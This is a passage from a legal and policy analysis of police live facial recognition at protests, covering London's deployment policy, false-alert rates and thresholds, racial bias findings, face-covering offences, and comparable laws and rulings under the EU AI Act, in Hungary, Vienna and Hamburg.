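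Officers must also consider discrimination, including on the basis of political opinion. This matters when two groups march on the same day and police scan only one of them. Intelligence that one group was more likely to be violent could justify scanning only that group, but dislike of its opinions could not. Outsiders will rarely be able to check the reason, because police will not usually publish the intelligence.

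### What a marcher could foresee

Someone planning to join the Oxford Street march could learn a good deal from the policy with a lawyer's help. Attending a peaceful protest is not alone a ground for putting someone on a watchlist. The deletion rules set out what will happen to marchers' data, and the rules on notices and signs should give most marchers a chance to learn about the cameras before they reach them.

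The marcher could not know in advance whether police would use the cameras that day. Police might decide to use them under the hotspot rule, after receiving new intelligence about the event, or because they have started looking for a particular person. They may withhold advance notice in urgent cases, or when an announcement would endanger a source or an operation based on specific intelligence. The marcher might then learn of the cameras only on reaching the signs.

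Even an advance announcement may not help people avoid the cameras. Carlo complained that social media notices did not show clearly enough where the cameras would be and that some signs were inadequate. The judges treated this as a criticism of how police apply the policy, not of its quality as law. That distinction is reasonable for an occasional bad sign, but if notices regularly failed to tell people where the cameras were, the published rule on openness would protect marchers much less than it appears to.

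London's policy mostly gives marchers the adequate indication that *Malone* requires, except where it leaves officers to decide which offences threaten public safety and which station is nearest. The clearest omission is a specific rule on when the aim is important enough to justify scanning a protest, but courts might treat that as a question of proportionality.

### Deployments at and near protests

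Police in Britain used live facial recognition at protests well before the London policy existed. South Wales Police had cameras at the protest that Bridges attended in March 2018. The Metropolitan Police announced that it would use the technology at the King's Coronation in May 2023, where republicans planned to demonstrate.

Yet the force's Commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said in September 2025 that it had never used live facial recognition at a protest in London, according to Jaffer's *Met Police boss explains decision to not use facial recognition*. His statement is consistent with the force's use of the technology at the Coronation only if a ceremony where people protest does not count as a protest.

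Rowley was answering questions about that month's Unite the Kingdom march, led by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. Police had used the cameras at the Notting Hill Carnival a few weeks earlier, and critics accused the force of double standards. Rowley said there was no "intelligence basis" for using the cameras at the march, although police made 24 arrests there for offences including violent disorder and assault.

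The force did use facial recognition for Robinson's next march, on 16 May 2026, the same day as a pro-Palestinian march in London. Police Professional reports that the cameras were meant to find people suspected of posing a risk to public safety in connection with Unite the Kingdom, and that this was their first use in a protest policing operation in London. According to Sylhet Mirror's *Forty-three arrests after enormous £4.5m police operation keeps rival protests apart* (2026), police chose Euston and King's Cross St Pancras for the cameras because people were likely to arrive there for the march.

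The log has one entry for that day, at King's Cross, under the rule for public events. It records these figures:

- the deployment lasted 4 hours and 22 minutes
- the watchlist contained 17,314 people
- the cameras scanned about 13,111 faces
- the system produced three alerts, and police made three arrests.

The log records no false alerts and no confirmed true ones, but all three alerts led to arrests, so the missing true alerts are probably a clerical mistake. Police had made 43 arrests at the two protests by that evening. The cameras contributed to a small share of these, and scanned about 4,400 people for each arrest they contributed to. These figures do not show whether the cameras prevented violence, because someone who knew that police were looking for them might have stayed away.

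The watchlist contained more people than the cameras scanned. It was also almost as long as the ordinary hotspot list of 17,550 people that police used in Croydon the day before. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* describes each watchlist as bespoke and intelligence-led. The similar length suggests that the May watchlist went far beyond people with a known connection to the march, though it does not prove that the two lists contained the same people. The policy permits this, since many of its categories require no such connection.

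The UK's Biometrics Commissioner warned before the deployment that police could face legal action over misidentifications and breaches of fundamental rights, according to Biometric Update's *UK watchdog warns of legal risks as London police deploy LFR at protest*. Big Brother Watch objected to police using facial recognition at a protest while also building it into CCTV. Its legal and policy officer, Jasleen Chaggar, warned of "a nation of suspects" in *Facial recognition technology used at London protest for the first time* (2026).

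These decisions suggest that the intelligence requirement can restrain the police. They did not scan the September march despite its size, and only one of the 15 event deployments they recorded in 2026 was on the day of those protests. The other 14 were at or near the Carnival or football matches, or had no named event. But the decisions could also reflect a change in what senior officers were willing to do. Without an independent check on the intelligence, the public cannot tell which explanation is right.

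### Face coverings

Marchers in England and Wales can generally wear masks to avoid being identified by the cameras, but police can restrict this in certain areas. Under section 60AA of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, officers in those areas can make someone remove a face covering, and can seize it, if they reasonably believe that the person is wearing it wholly or mainly to conceal their identity. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 public order offences factsheet* explains that people could remove a covering when told to, move elsewhere and put it back on.

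The Crime and Policing Act 2026 made it an offence to conceal one's identity at a protest in a designated area. According to Byline Times (2026), it came into force on 29 June, about six weeks after the King's Cross deployment. Police may designate an area if they expect a protest there to involve offences and consider designation "expedient" to prevent or limit them. Liberty, a human rights organisation, lists a maximum penalty of one month in prison, a £1,000 fine or both. People have a defence if they cover their faces for health, religious or work reasons.

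A designation can last up to 24 hours, and police can extend it for another 24, as Whetton (2025) explained in *Legislating against concealing identity at protests* when the law was still a bill. This is much narrower than the search power in *Gillan*, which covered all of London for years. But the condition that a designation be "expedient" is the same weak one that the Strasbourg court criticised in that case. The requirement that a protest is likely to involve offences is a stronger limit, although a few offenders in a large peaceful crowd might satisfy it.

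For this offence, foreseeability means that people must be able to tell when wearing a mask becomes illegal. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Strasburger objected that people could commit the offence without knowing it. The minister replied that police would have to give written notice of the offence, the area and the period. Liberty notes that police must take all reasonable steps to inform people. A marcher who joins halfway along the route could still miss the notice, and the defences do not include an honest mistake or a wish to avoid facial recognition.

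People who cover their faces near the cameras could attract police attention even outside a designated area. Carlo said she had seen officers stop people for this at several deployments. At London Bridge in February 2024, an officer accepted that covering the face was legal but told her it was "suspicious activity" and entitled him to stop someone. The judges did not investigate the claim because it concerned how police applied the policy. If officers regularly acted this way, people who covered their faces to avoid a scan would risk being stopped.

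The cameras and the mask offence together can restrict protesters more than either does alone. A marcher can cover their face and keep marching if police use only cameras, but if police also designate the area, the marcher has to accept the scan, leave or risk a criminal conviction. An officer deciding whether to use the cameras should therefore take the designation into account. The September 2024 policy gives no specific guidance on this offence, which did not yet exist.

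## Watchlists, thresholds and error rates that are hard to disclose

The Metropolitan Police's policy limits whom officers may look for and where, but a marcher who is not on a watchlist can still trigger a false alert. How often this happens depends on the software, its settings and the length of the watchlist, and the policy leaves most of these choices to the force. Because the "prescribed by law" test developed in cases about officials' decisions, courts have rarely had to decide how it applies to software errors.

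### Two figures called the false alert rate

In live facial recognition, police and journalists use "false alert rate" for two different figures. According to BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the Metropolitan Police put its rate at 0.0003% in its 2025 annual report. South West Londoner calculated a rate of 0.56% for 2025 from the force's deployment records. The force divided the number of false alerts by the number of faces scanned, while the newspaper divided it by the total number of alerts.

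The force's figure approximates the false positive identification rate, which is the share of scanned people not on the watchlist who trigger an alert. A passer-by can use it to estimate their chance of being picked out by mistake. The newspaper's figure is more useful to an officer who has just received an alert and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. That likelihood depends heavily on how many people on the watchlist walk past.

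The share of alerts that are false can differ greatly from the share of scanned faces that trigger a false alert, as a British Transport Police trial shows. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the force had scanned more than 330,000 faces at London railway stations and received one alert, which was false. The error rate was therefore 100% of alerts but only about one in 330,000 faces. Entries in the Metropolitan Police log for January to mid-October 2026 total 17 false alerts among about 2,880 alerts and 4.65 million faces, which is 0.6% of alerts, or one face in about 270,000.

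The railway trial had about the same rate of false alerts per face as the London deployments, but judged by its results it was a failure. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the trial cost £320,000 and had scanned more than 500,000 faces by September without leading directly to an arrest.

Neither figure counts missed matches, where someone on the watchlist walks past and the system does not recognise them. Police records cannot show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist were in the crowd. To measure it, researchers have to put volunteers on a test watchlist and send them past the cameras.

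### How watchlist size and threshold change the errors

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes a test of this kind by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, for the London and South Wales forces. In the summer of 2022, about 400 volunteers, mainly extras from acting agencies but also some police cadets, walked past the cameras during five real deployments. Most did so about ten times.

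The researchers later replayed the video through NeoFace V4, the software both forces used at the time. To count false alerts, they compared the volunteers' faces with about 178,000 custody photographs of other people. They then added the volunteers' own photographs, and at a threshold of 0.6 the system recognised 89% of the volunteers. Mansfield estimated that with a watchlist of 10,000, about one in 6,000 people not on the list (0.017%) would trigger a false alert.

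The estimate assumes that false alerts rise roughly in proportion to the length of the watchlist. The software compares each face with every image on the list, and each comparison carries a tiny risk of a false match. If that risk is *p* and the list has *N* images, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is almost exactly *N* × *p* when the result is small. With 178,000 images on the list, the test produced false alerts for 0.3% of walks, or about one false match in 59 million comparisons. Dividing 0.3% by 17.8 gives the rate for a list of 10,000.

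Doubling the watchlist therefore roughly doubles the false alerts. It hardly affects missed matches, because the right photograph is still on the list.

The threshold affects both kinds of error. Suppose 100,000 people who are not on a watchlist of 10,000 walk past the cameras, along with 100 people who are. The rates from the 2022 test would produce these results:

| Threshold | False alerts | Listed people recognised | Listed people missed | Share of alerts that are false |
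|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 65 | 94 | 6 | 41% |
| 0.58 | 27 | 88 | 12 | 23% |
| 0.60 | 14 | 85 | 15 | 14% |
| 0.60, with looser face detection | 17 | 89 | 11 | 16% |
| 0.62 | fewer than 4 | 82 | 18 | under 5% |
| 0.64 | fewer than 4 | 79 | 21 | under 5% |

Raising the threshold from 0.56 to 0.64 would spare more than 60 people a false alert, but the system would miss 15 more people police were looking for. Which setting is better depends on what police are trying to do. If they fear a stabbing at a march, a missed match could be much more serious than a few minutes of mistaken questioning. If they are looking for people who failed to appear in court, questioning dozens of innocent marchers is harder to justify.

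The two rows for 0.60 use different face detection settings, which determine how clear a face must be, and how directly it must be turned toward the camera, before the software tries to match it. With looser settings, the software finds four more listed people and produces three more false alerts. A rule that fixed only the threshold would leave police free to change the results by adjusting these settings.

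The share of alerts that are false also rises if fewer listed people turn up. With looser face detection and only ten listed people in the crowd, the system would recognise about nine of them and still produce 17 false alerts. About 65% of the alerts would be false, instead of 16%, with the same software and settings.

### Why London records so few false alerts

London's watchlists in 2026 have averaged around 17,800 entries. At the rate from the 2022 test, a list of that length would produce about 30 false alerts for every 100,000 people scanned, but the log shows fewer than one.

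The main reason is probably the higher threshold. The 2022 test produced no false alerts at 0.64, even with 178,000 photographs. The force may also have improved its software since then, and its real watchlists differ from the test list, which had equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups.

The way police count faces could also lower the rate. The log gives only an estimate of the faces seen, which may include faces that were turned down or poorly captured and so were unlikely to match anyone. The volunteers, by contrast, were told not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera.

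Some false alerts may be missing from the log. Police classified about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed, and left at least 13 unclassified. The log also contains errors, such as a false alert rate for Uxbridge on 1 October that is a hundred times too low. But even if all the unconfirmed and unclassified alerts were false, the total would be fewer than two false alerts per 100,000 people, so false alerts in London have become rare.

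A single deployment without a false alert is much weaker evidence. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, one can be about 95% confident that its probability is below 3/*n*. The cameras at King's Cross on the day of the May 2026 protests scanned about 13,111 faces, and police recorded no false alerts. By this rule, the false positive identification rate in that crowd could have been as high as one in 4,400, which is worse than the one in 6,000 that the 2022 test found at the lower threshold.

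The same caution applies to the test itself. The volunteers made about 4,000 walks without a false alert at 0.64, which suggests a rate below four per 100,000 people for a list of 10,000. But the walks were not independent, because a volunteer who resembles someone on the list is likely to do so on every walk. At 0.62, for example, one volunteer caused both false alerts. Counting each volunteer as one trial would raise the upper limit to about 40 per 100,000. London's log, with millions of faces, is better evidence that the rate at 0.64 is low.

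### Differences by race and sex

A low average false alert rate can hide a higher risk for some groups. In the 2022 test, 33 volunteers triggered a false alert at a threshold of 0.56. Of these, 22 were Black and three were White, although Black volunteers made 29% of the walks and White volunteers 45%. The difference by race was statistically significant. There was almost no difference by sex, with 16 women and 17 men.

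At a threshold of 0.60, at most seven volunteers triggered false alerts, depending on the face detection settings, and none was White. Mansfield found that this ethnic difference was not statistically significant and recommended a threshold of 0.6 or higher. With so few people, however, the test could have missed a real difference. In the same study, Mansfield used still photographs and a watchlist that resembled London's arrest records to estimate false positive identification rates. The rate was about one in 4,300 for Black men, one in 4,600 for Asian men and one in 4,700 for Black women. For White people and Asian women, it was below one in 10,000.

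Big Brother Watch (2023) responded that the test had confirmed "significant race and sex biases" and that reducing them depended on settings police could choose. The evidence is stronger for racial bias than for sex bias. The system recognised Black women least often, at 83%, but this result fell just short of statistical significance.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used the same video from 2022 and found the problem in another company's software too. At a threshold of 55 on that product's own scale, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers and gave a false alert for about one person in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000. At 50, the differences between ethnic groups and between sexes were statistically significant, and the false-alert rate for the worst-affected group was above one in 1,000.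 The laboratory concluded that the software did not treat groups equitably at that setting.

The College of Policing suggests that the false positive identification rate should be below one in 1,000 in most situations. Police could meet this standard and still produce almost 20 false alerts at a march of 20,000 people. This limit is also more than 250 times London's 2026 rate, so it hardly limits what the Metropolitan Police does now.

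London's false alerts may be racially skewed even at the higher threshold. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) covers the year to September 2025, when deployments led to 962 arrests. The cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts. The BBC reports that eight of these were on Black people. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

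Eight out of ten is a large imbalance, even in such a small sample. If a third of the people scanned had been Black, chance would produce eight or more Black people among ten false alerts only about once in 300 times. About half of the people scanned would have to have been Black for that probability to reach 5%, the usual limit for statistical significance. That may be true of some deployments, but it seems unlikely for London as a whole.

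Nobody can properly check whether the technology discriminates by race or sex, because the system deletes the data of people who do not trigger an alert. The Court of Appeal noticed this problem in *Bridges*, although it considered the deletion a crucial safeguard for privacy. South Wales Police had analysed its alerts for bias, but did not know the race or sex of everyone else the cameras had scanned.

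The make-up of the watchlist, as well as the software, can affect how false alerts are distributed, as the National Physical Laboratory notes. If a watchlist contains a high proportion of young Black men, a young Black man who walks past has more opportunities to be mistaken for one of them. Raising the threshold would reduce these mistakes, but to deal with the imbalance, police would have to look at whom they put on the list.

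#### Retrospective searches

Retrospective searches may expose protesters to different errors. In the 2022 test, the software used in London and South Wales put the right person at the top of the results in every search. But those searches had no threshold and always returned the most similar faces, so if police search for a protester whose photograph is not in the database, the software will return other people's faces.

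The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested a different product, which police use to search the Police National Database. The government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* acknowledges that the test found bias, but expresses confidence that training and procedures protect the public from it. The Home Office and police leaders nevertheless supported an inspection. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents elected officials who oversee police forces, said that the absence of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design", according to DIGIT. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, complained that nobody had told it about the bias earlier.

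### What the published rules leave open

None of the London policy's six conditions for a deployment is specifically about the threshold. Holgate and Farbey describe the threshold only as a "pre-set number" and quote no rule on what that number should be.

The force used a threshold of 0.64 for every deployment in its 2026 log, so individual officers do not seem to vary it. But this is a consistent practice rather than a rule. The force raised the threshold from 0.6 to 0.64 two months before it adopted its current policy, and could apparently lower it again without changing that policy. A marcher can look up the threshold in the log after a deployment, but cannot rely on the policy to know it beforehand.

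Watchlists have also grown. Before the 2022 test, the Metropolitan Police had never used a list of more than 10,000 images. The first list in the 2026 log had 16,843 entries and the last, in October, had 18,561. If nothing else had changed, the longer lists would have almost doubled each passer-by's risk of a false alert since 2022. The rules on who may be on a watchlist limit its length only indirectly, through the number of people who fit the categories.

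The log also supports the claimants' suspicion in the London case that police reuse watchlists. On 22 September, for example, the lists for Tooting and Hammersmith both had 18,461 entries. Either police used the same list in both places, or local suspects were a very small part of each list.

A new version of the software can change the results more than any of this, even if a force keeps the same policy. An earlier version of NeoFace recognised only about 72% of the people it should have, and gave a false alert for about one person in 1,000 with lists of 2,000 to 4,000 images. Scaled to a list of 10,000, that would be 250 to 500 false alerts per 100,000 people, compared with 17 for the version tested in 2022.

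### Why police do not publish more

The Metropolitan Police refused a freedom of information request about how it compiles its watchlist, arguing that a disclosure to one person is a release to the world and could make the force less effective. This is a good reason to withhold the names on a list or the intelligence about a particular suspect, since someone who knew that police were looking for them could avoid the cameras. But the force already publishes the threshold, the length of the list and the number of false alerts after each deployment and continues to make arrests, so the argument is a poor reason to withhold those figures.

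In *Bridges*, the manufacturer of the software refused to reveal details of the faces it had used to train the system because it wanted to protect its commercial secrets. An expert for Edward Bridges said that without this information he could not tell whether the training data was biased. South Wales Police had not tested the software for bias or asked anyone independent to do so.

The Court of Appeal ruled that the force had breached the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The judges thought the manufacturer's wish for confidentiality might be understandable, but it did not relieve the police of their own duty to find out whether the software had an unacceptable bias. They did not find that the software discriminated.

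The Justice Gap's *Automatic facial recognition secures a victory in all but name* dismisses this part of the ruling as "form over substance", because the force's only failure was not considering possible discrimination in its assessments. This underestimates what the duty can achieve, since a force that has to investigate bias may find a problem that it then has to deal with. A year after the judgment, the Metropolitan Police obtained funding for the test that revealed the differences by race at lower thresholds.

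That test also shows that police can measure errors without knowing a company's secrets. The researchers put faces in front of the system and counted the results, and did not need to know how the manufacturer had trained it. Commercial confidentiality can prevent outsiders from learning why the software makes more mistakes about some groups, but it does not excuse a police force for being unaware of the disparity.

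Sometimes police cannot publish an error rate because nobody has measured it for that kind of crowd. In the 2022 test, the system recognised 91% of volunteers when no more than 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera, but 85% when it was busier. On the most crowded day, it recognised 77% of volunteers shorter than 170 cm and 91% of taller ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of the shorter volunteers. The system could therefore miss many matches in a dense march.

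Other conditions at a protest could also affect error rates. All five days of the test were bright and sunny. In Cardiff, the heat made the cameras fail, and their replacement recognised far fewer people until the researchers adjusted its settings. The test did not assess people wearing face masks, who are common at some demonstrations. The researchers also had to ignore every match with an ordinary member of the public, since they could not tell which were correct.

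A force may discover problems only after it starts using a system. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live facial recognition after identifying possible risks of inaccuracy and bias. Before a march, a force could publish an estimated error rate, with a range of uncertainty, based on earlier tests and deployments, but it could not honestly promise a particular rate.

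### Whether the legal test misses error

Suppose Parliament passed a law requiring police to scan every large march with a particular version of the software, a threshold of 0.56 and a watchlist of about 17,300 people, and to question everyone who triggered an alert. At the rates from the 2022 test, police would question about 22 people by mistake at a march of 20,000. If the false alerts followed the pattern in that test, most of those people would be Black.

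A law can strictly bind police and still require them to use an inaccurate facial recognition system. Interference with a protest under such a law might well be "prescribed by law", so protesters would have to argue that it was disproportionate or discriminatory. The European Court of Human Rights did not include accuracy in its lists of safeguards for secret surveillance.

This division is sensible because the number of acceptable mistakes depends on what police hope to achieve, which is a matter of proportionality. If accuracy counted towards legality, a force could try to defend vague rules by pointing to accurate software.

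In *Bridges*, the High Court said that the legal framework need not define the "sensitivity settings", which supports leaving the threshold out of the rules. The High Court had said the same about watchlist offences. The Court of Appeal later required clearer rules on watchlists but did not criticise the High Court's view on settings. Holgate and Farbey repeated that view without comment, and the claimants in their case did not challenge the threshold. A protester who argued that the policy must include the threshold would therefore be asking the courts to go further than they have so far.

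There are good arguments for going further. Lord Sumption said in *Gallagher* that a legal rule must sufficiently constrain an official's judgment about when, in what circumstances or "against whom" to use a power. The threshold affects whom officers approach. At the imagined march, a threshold of 0.56 would produce about 22 false alerts, while London's record at 0.64 suggests there would usually be none. If police can choose freely between these settings, they have discretion over how many innocent people are flagged.

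Police could set a lower threshold for one group's march than for another's. They could also lower it when under pressure to make arrests, and Black marchers would probably bear more of the resulting errors. However, an officer cannot lower it to target one marcher out of malice, as a constable could have done with the search power in *Gillan*, because a threshold applies equally to everyone who walks past.

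An officer checks each alert before anyone is questioned, which should prevent some mistakes. But this check did not protect Shaun Thompson, whom officers questioned despite their doubts.

A rule on settings also looks more practical now than it did in 2019. London's policy already contains numerical limits, such as the top quarter for crime hotspots, and the force has kept its threshold at 0.64 for more than two years. The main difficulty is that a threshold has meaning only for a particular product and version, so a score of 0.64 in NeoFace cannot be compared with a score of 55 in Apollo 4. A limit on the false positive identification rate would carry over to new software better, provided that police tested each new version and published the results.

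Even a strict threshold would not prevent every foreseeable mistake. The 2022 test included a pair of identical twins, whose photographs scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other. These scores were typical of two photographs of the same person, so a threshold high enough to tell the twins apart would make the system miss many of the people police were looking for. For people with a close lookalike, such as Thompson, whose brother resembled him, clear rules on what officers may do after a doubtful alert would help more than a higher threshold.

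The argument for treating the threshold as a question of legality is therefore strongest if officers can change it for a particular deployment. If a force has to set it centrally and announce it in advance, the remaining dispute is about how many errors are acceptable, which is better decided under the proportionality test. English courts have given little guidance on that question because neither *Bridges* nor the 2026 case required them to rule on a false alert.

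## Statutes and regulators' decisions on facial recognition in Europe

English courts accept a police force's published policy as part of the "law" behind live facial recognition. Police in the European Union usually rely on statutes, but these vary as much as policies do. The EU's AI Act lists the crimes for which police may use live facial recognition and requires them to get approval from a judge or another independent authority. A 2025 Hungarian law lets police use facial recognition for any minor offence, including attending a banned march. Police in Vienna and Hamburg used facial recognition on images from protests under general powers that do not mention the technology.

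The disputes over these laws arose mainly under EU law and national constitutions, so they did not produce rulings on Article 11(2) of the Convention. But they raise the similar problem of how much of a police power the law has to specify.

### The EU's ban on live identification

The AI Act is a 2024 regulation that applies directly in all 27 EU countries, each of which has also ratified the Convention. It does not bind British police. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(h) has prohibited police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, which covers live facial recognition at a march. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes three narrow exceptions. Police may use the technology if it is strictly necessary to:

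- find missing people or particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- find or identify someone suspected of one of 16 types of crime listed in an annex, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

The annex includes murder, grievous bodily injury, rape and armed robbery. It leaves out public order offences and breaches of the conditions on a march. But it includes sabotage, which the Act does not define, so a prosecutor might try to apply the term to activists who damage a pipeline or railway.

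If the imagined Oxford Street march took place in an EU capital, the exceptions could cover a search for a man wanted for a serious stabbing. They would not cover a search for everyone who had missed a court hearing, or for people suspected of a scuffle at an earlier demonstration. London's policy allows police to put both groups on a watchlist.

Under Article 5(5), police can use the exceptions to the ban only if their country has its own law allowing it. That law must set detailed rules on how police request and use an authorisation and who supervises them, and it can allow fewer exceptions or offences than the Act does. A protester who applied to the European Court of Human Rights would mainly challenge the national law, because police would need it as their legal basis.

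Article 5 of the EU AI Act, reproduced online by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires a judge or an independent administrative authority to approve each use in advance, after a reasoned request. The decision binds the police. The authority must limit the time, area and people covered to what is strictly necessary. Police must also have assessed the effect on fundamental rights and registered the system in an EU database. In London, by contrast, an officer from the force seeking the deployment approves it.

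Police can start using facial recognition without approval in an emergency, but *Prohibited AI Practices*, an online guide to the Act, notes that they must request approval within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. The Act's preamble, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35*, limits this exception to cases where getting approval first is "effectively and objectively impossible". A march that the organisers announced weeks earlier would rarely qualify, unless police received new intelligence on the day.

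Police must notify the national data protection authority and another regulator of each use. National authorities report to the European Commission every year, and the Commission publishes the combined figures.

These rules restrict whom police may look for much more than whom they may scan. With a judge's approval, police could scan 20,000 peaceful marchers to find one suspect. They would have to consider the consequences for everyone's rights, but Article 5 has no separate rule for protests.

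Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* warns Britain against copying the Act, calling its safeguards "at best vague and at worst circumventable". The criticism is fair when applied to the terrorism exception, because police can rely on a threat that is only "foreseeable". It is less convincing for the list of crimes and the four-year minimum, which are more precise than anything in London's rules for public events.

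The Act's biggest gap for protesters concerns searches after the event. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the ban applies only to live identification. The Act regulates retrospective searches as "high-risk" and forbids untargeted ones that have no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. Police generally need authorisation to search for a suspect, but not to make an initial identification based on facts directly linked to the offence, so they could run a photograph of an unknown protester through a database without asking a judge. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025.

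### Hungary's law on minor offences

Hungary's parliament amended three Acts on 18 March 2025, six weeks after the EU ban took effect. According to the legal analysis *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*, the changes effectively banned LGBTQ demonstrations, including Budapest Pride. They also made taking part in a banned demonstration an infraction, or minor offence.

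Hungarian police could previously use facial recognition only for infractions that carried a custodial sentence. Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY* reports that they can now use it for all infractions, including jaywalking, and that parliament adopted the law in a single day. People who attend a banned event face fines of up to €550, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary to use FRT for LGBTQ+ surveillance*.

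The rule on offences is very clear, so anyone who commits an infraction can expect that police may use facial recognition to identify them. The law is therefore foreseeable in the sense that it guides the public, but it does little to limit officials. Police may identify every offender but do not have to, so they could pursue jaywalkers at one march and ignore them at another.

The ban on Pride was less clear. It relied on a 2021 law that prohibited showing children content about homosexuality or gender change. ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026) reports that police acknowledged four demonstrations for the International Day Against Homophobia in May 2025 and protected a small rainbow march. On 26 May they banned another march because it resembled earlier Pride events. Five days later the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, quashed their decision.

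With a small change, Hungary's law would be a perfect example of a clear law that fails on necessity. If parliament had named the banned marches and ordered police to identify and fine everyone who attended, the law would be entirely clear but still very unlikely to pass the necessity test that Russia failed in *Glukhin*. Hungary's maximum fine is about twice the one Glukhin received, but joining a peaceful march is no more dangerous than what he did, which was to carry a cardboard figure on the underground.

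The Hungarian law may also breach the AI Act, depending on how police use it. A Commission spokesman said in heise online's *Pride parades* that the Act's ban applies if police identify people live, but not if they do so afterwards. Live use would be unlawful because infractions are not on the Act's list of crimes. The Act also counts identification after a short delay as "real-time", to stop police from evading the ban, so the ban could cover an officer who photographs a marcher and searches for the face minutes later.

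ECNL, a European organisation that supports civil society, reports in *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* that people saw facial recognition vans at Pride events in Budapest and Pécs in 2025. Their presence does not prove that police identified anyone live. But *Glukhin* would help a marcher whether police searched live or retrospectively, because the Strasbourg court objected to both in that case.

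The threat of identification did not prevent a large turnout. Dallas Voice (2026) reports that more than 100,000 people defied the ban on Budapest Pride in 2025, and Modern Ghana's *LGBTQ rights in Hungary* (2026) puts the figure at up to 200,000. The ban had turned the march into one of the largest protests against the government in years, so the turnout does not show how many people stayed at home for fear of a fine.

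Péter Magyar replaced Viktor Orbán as prime minister in May 2026. The new interior minister said that Pride "must be made possible", but the government did not plan to repeal the restrictions immediately, according to Brussels Signal's *Hungary new governement backs Budapest pride* (2026). Police then approved the 2026 march. Nobody could have predicted the approval from the wording of the assembly law alone. The change of government probably mattered, as did an April ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that the 2021 law breached EU law.

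On 13 October 2026, parliament voted to remove the LGBTQ restrictions from the 2021 law. AFP called the vote the first significant step towards lifting such restrictions under Magyar, according to Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026). The vote took away the main reason for banning Pride, but as of December 2026 parliament does not appear to have repealed the 2025 extension of facial recognition. If the extension remains in force, police can still use the technology for infractions unrelated to Pride.

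### A protest photograph in Vienna

In March 2023, police photographed a man at a climate protest in Vienna. They later compared his picture with a central database of more than 600,000 faces and found a match, which led to a criminal investigation. The authorities dropped it because they found no wrongdoing. He learned about the search only when he asked to see the data police held on him.

The digital rights organisation epicenter.works complained to Austria's data protection authority on his behalf. In July 2026, epicenter.works reported that the authority had ruled the search unlawful (*Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*).

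Police had relied on section 75 of the Security Police Act, which allows them to compare identification data in general terms. Parliament originally wrote the provision for fingerprint records, and it does not mention facial recognition. By epicenter.works' account, the authority accepted two arguments, both based on the EU's 2016 directive on data protection in law enforcement:

- Article 8 requires national law to specify the objectives of the processing, the data involved and its purposes, and section 75 was too general to do this for facial recognition.
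- Article 11, which deals with automated decisions, requires the law itself to contain safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention.

Police had pointed to their internal technical and organisational measures. The authority did not accept these as a substitute for safeguards in law.

The second argument is hard to reconcile with the English cases. Britain wrote the same directive into the Data Protection Act 2018 before it left the EU, yet English courts let police policies supply much of the detail. Part of the difference is that London's police publish their policy. But if the safeguards must be in law and police cannot create them, publishing the policy may not be enough.

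This account of the decision comes from epicenter.works, which was on the winning side. It also concludes that every search since 2020 that relied only on section 75 lacked a valid legal basis. The authority decided one man's complaint, but the conclusion follows from its reasoning, because the gap is in the statute, not in how police handled his photograph.

### Hamburg's database of faces from the G20 protests

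Hamburg police built a database of protesters' faces after large demonstrations and serious rioting during the G20 summit in July 2017. They collected about 32,000 image and video files from their own cameras, railway stations, the internet and members of the public. Software turned every face it found into a biometric template. When investigators had a picture of a suspect, they searched the templates to see where else that person appeared. A prosecutor ordered each search, and officers checked the matches.

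This reversed the usual retrospective search, because police were looking for a few suspects in a database made up mostly of strangers who had marched, caught a train or walked through someone's video. Police had carried out 782 searches by September 2019, according to *Face recognition after G20* (2019).

In HmbBfDI's *Anordnung* (2018), Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Johannes Caspar, ordered police to delete the templates but did not object to the original recordings. Police relied on section 48 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which allows them to process biometric data if "strictly necessary" for their work. Caspar considered this far too vague for a measure that could reveal who had attended a demonstration and that affected thousands of people who had given no reason for suspicion. In his view, the legislature had to specify the technology, the offences, the kind and quantity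 of recordings and the period they could cover. It also had to require a procedural safeguard such as a judge's approval.

The city government challenged the order and won. In Verwaltungsgericht Hamburg's *17 K 203/19* (2019), the administrative court gave three main reasons:

- Caspar could act only against what police were actually doing, but he had relied on what they might do with the database, such as reconstructing people's movements.
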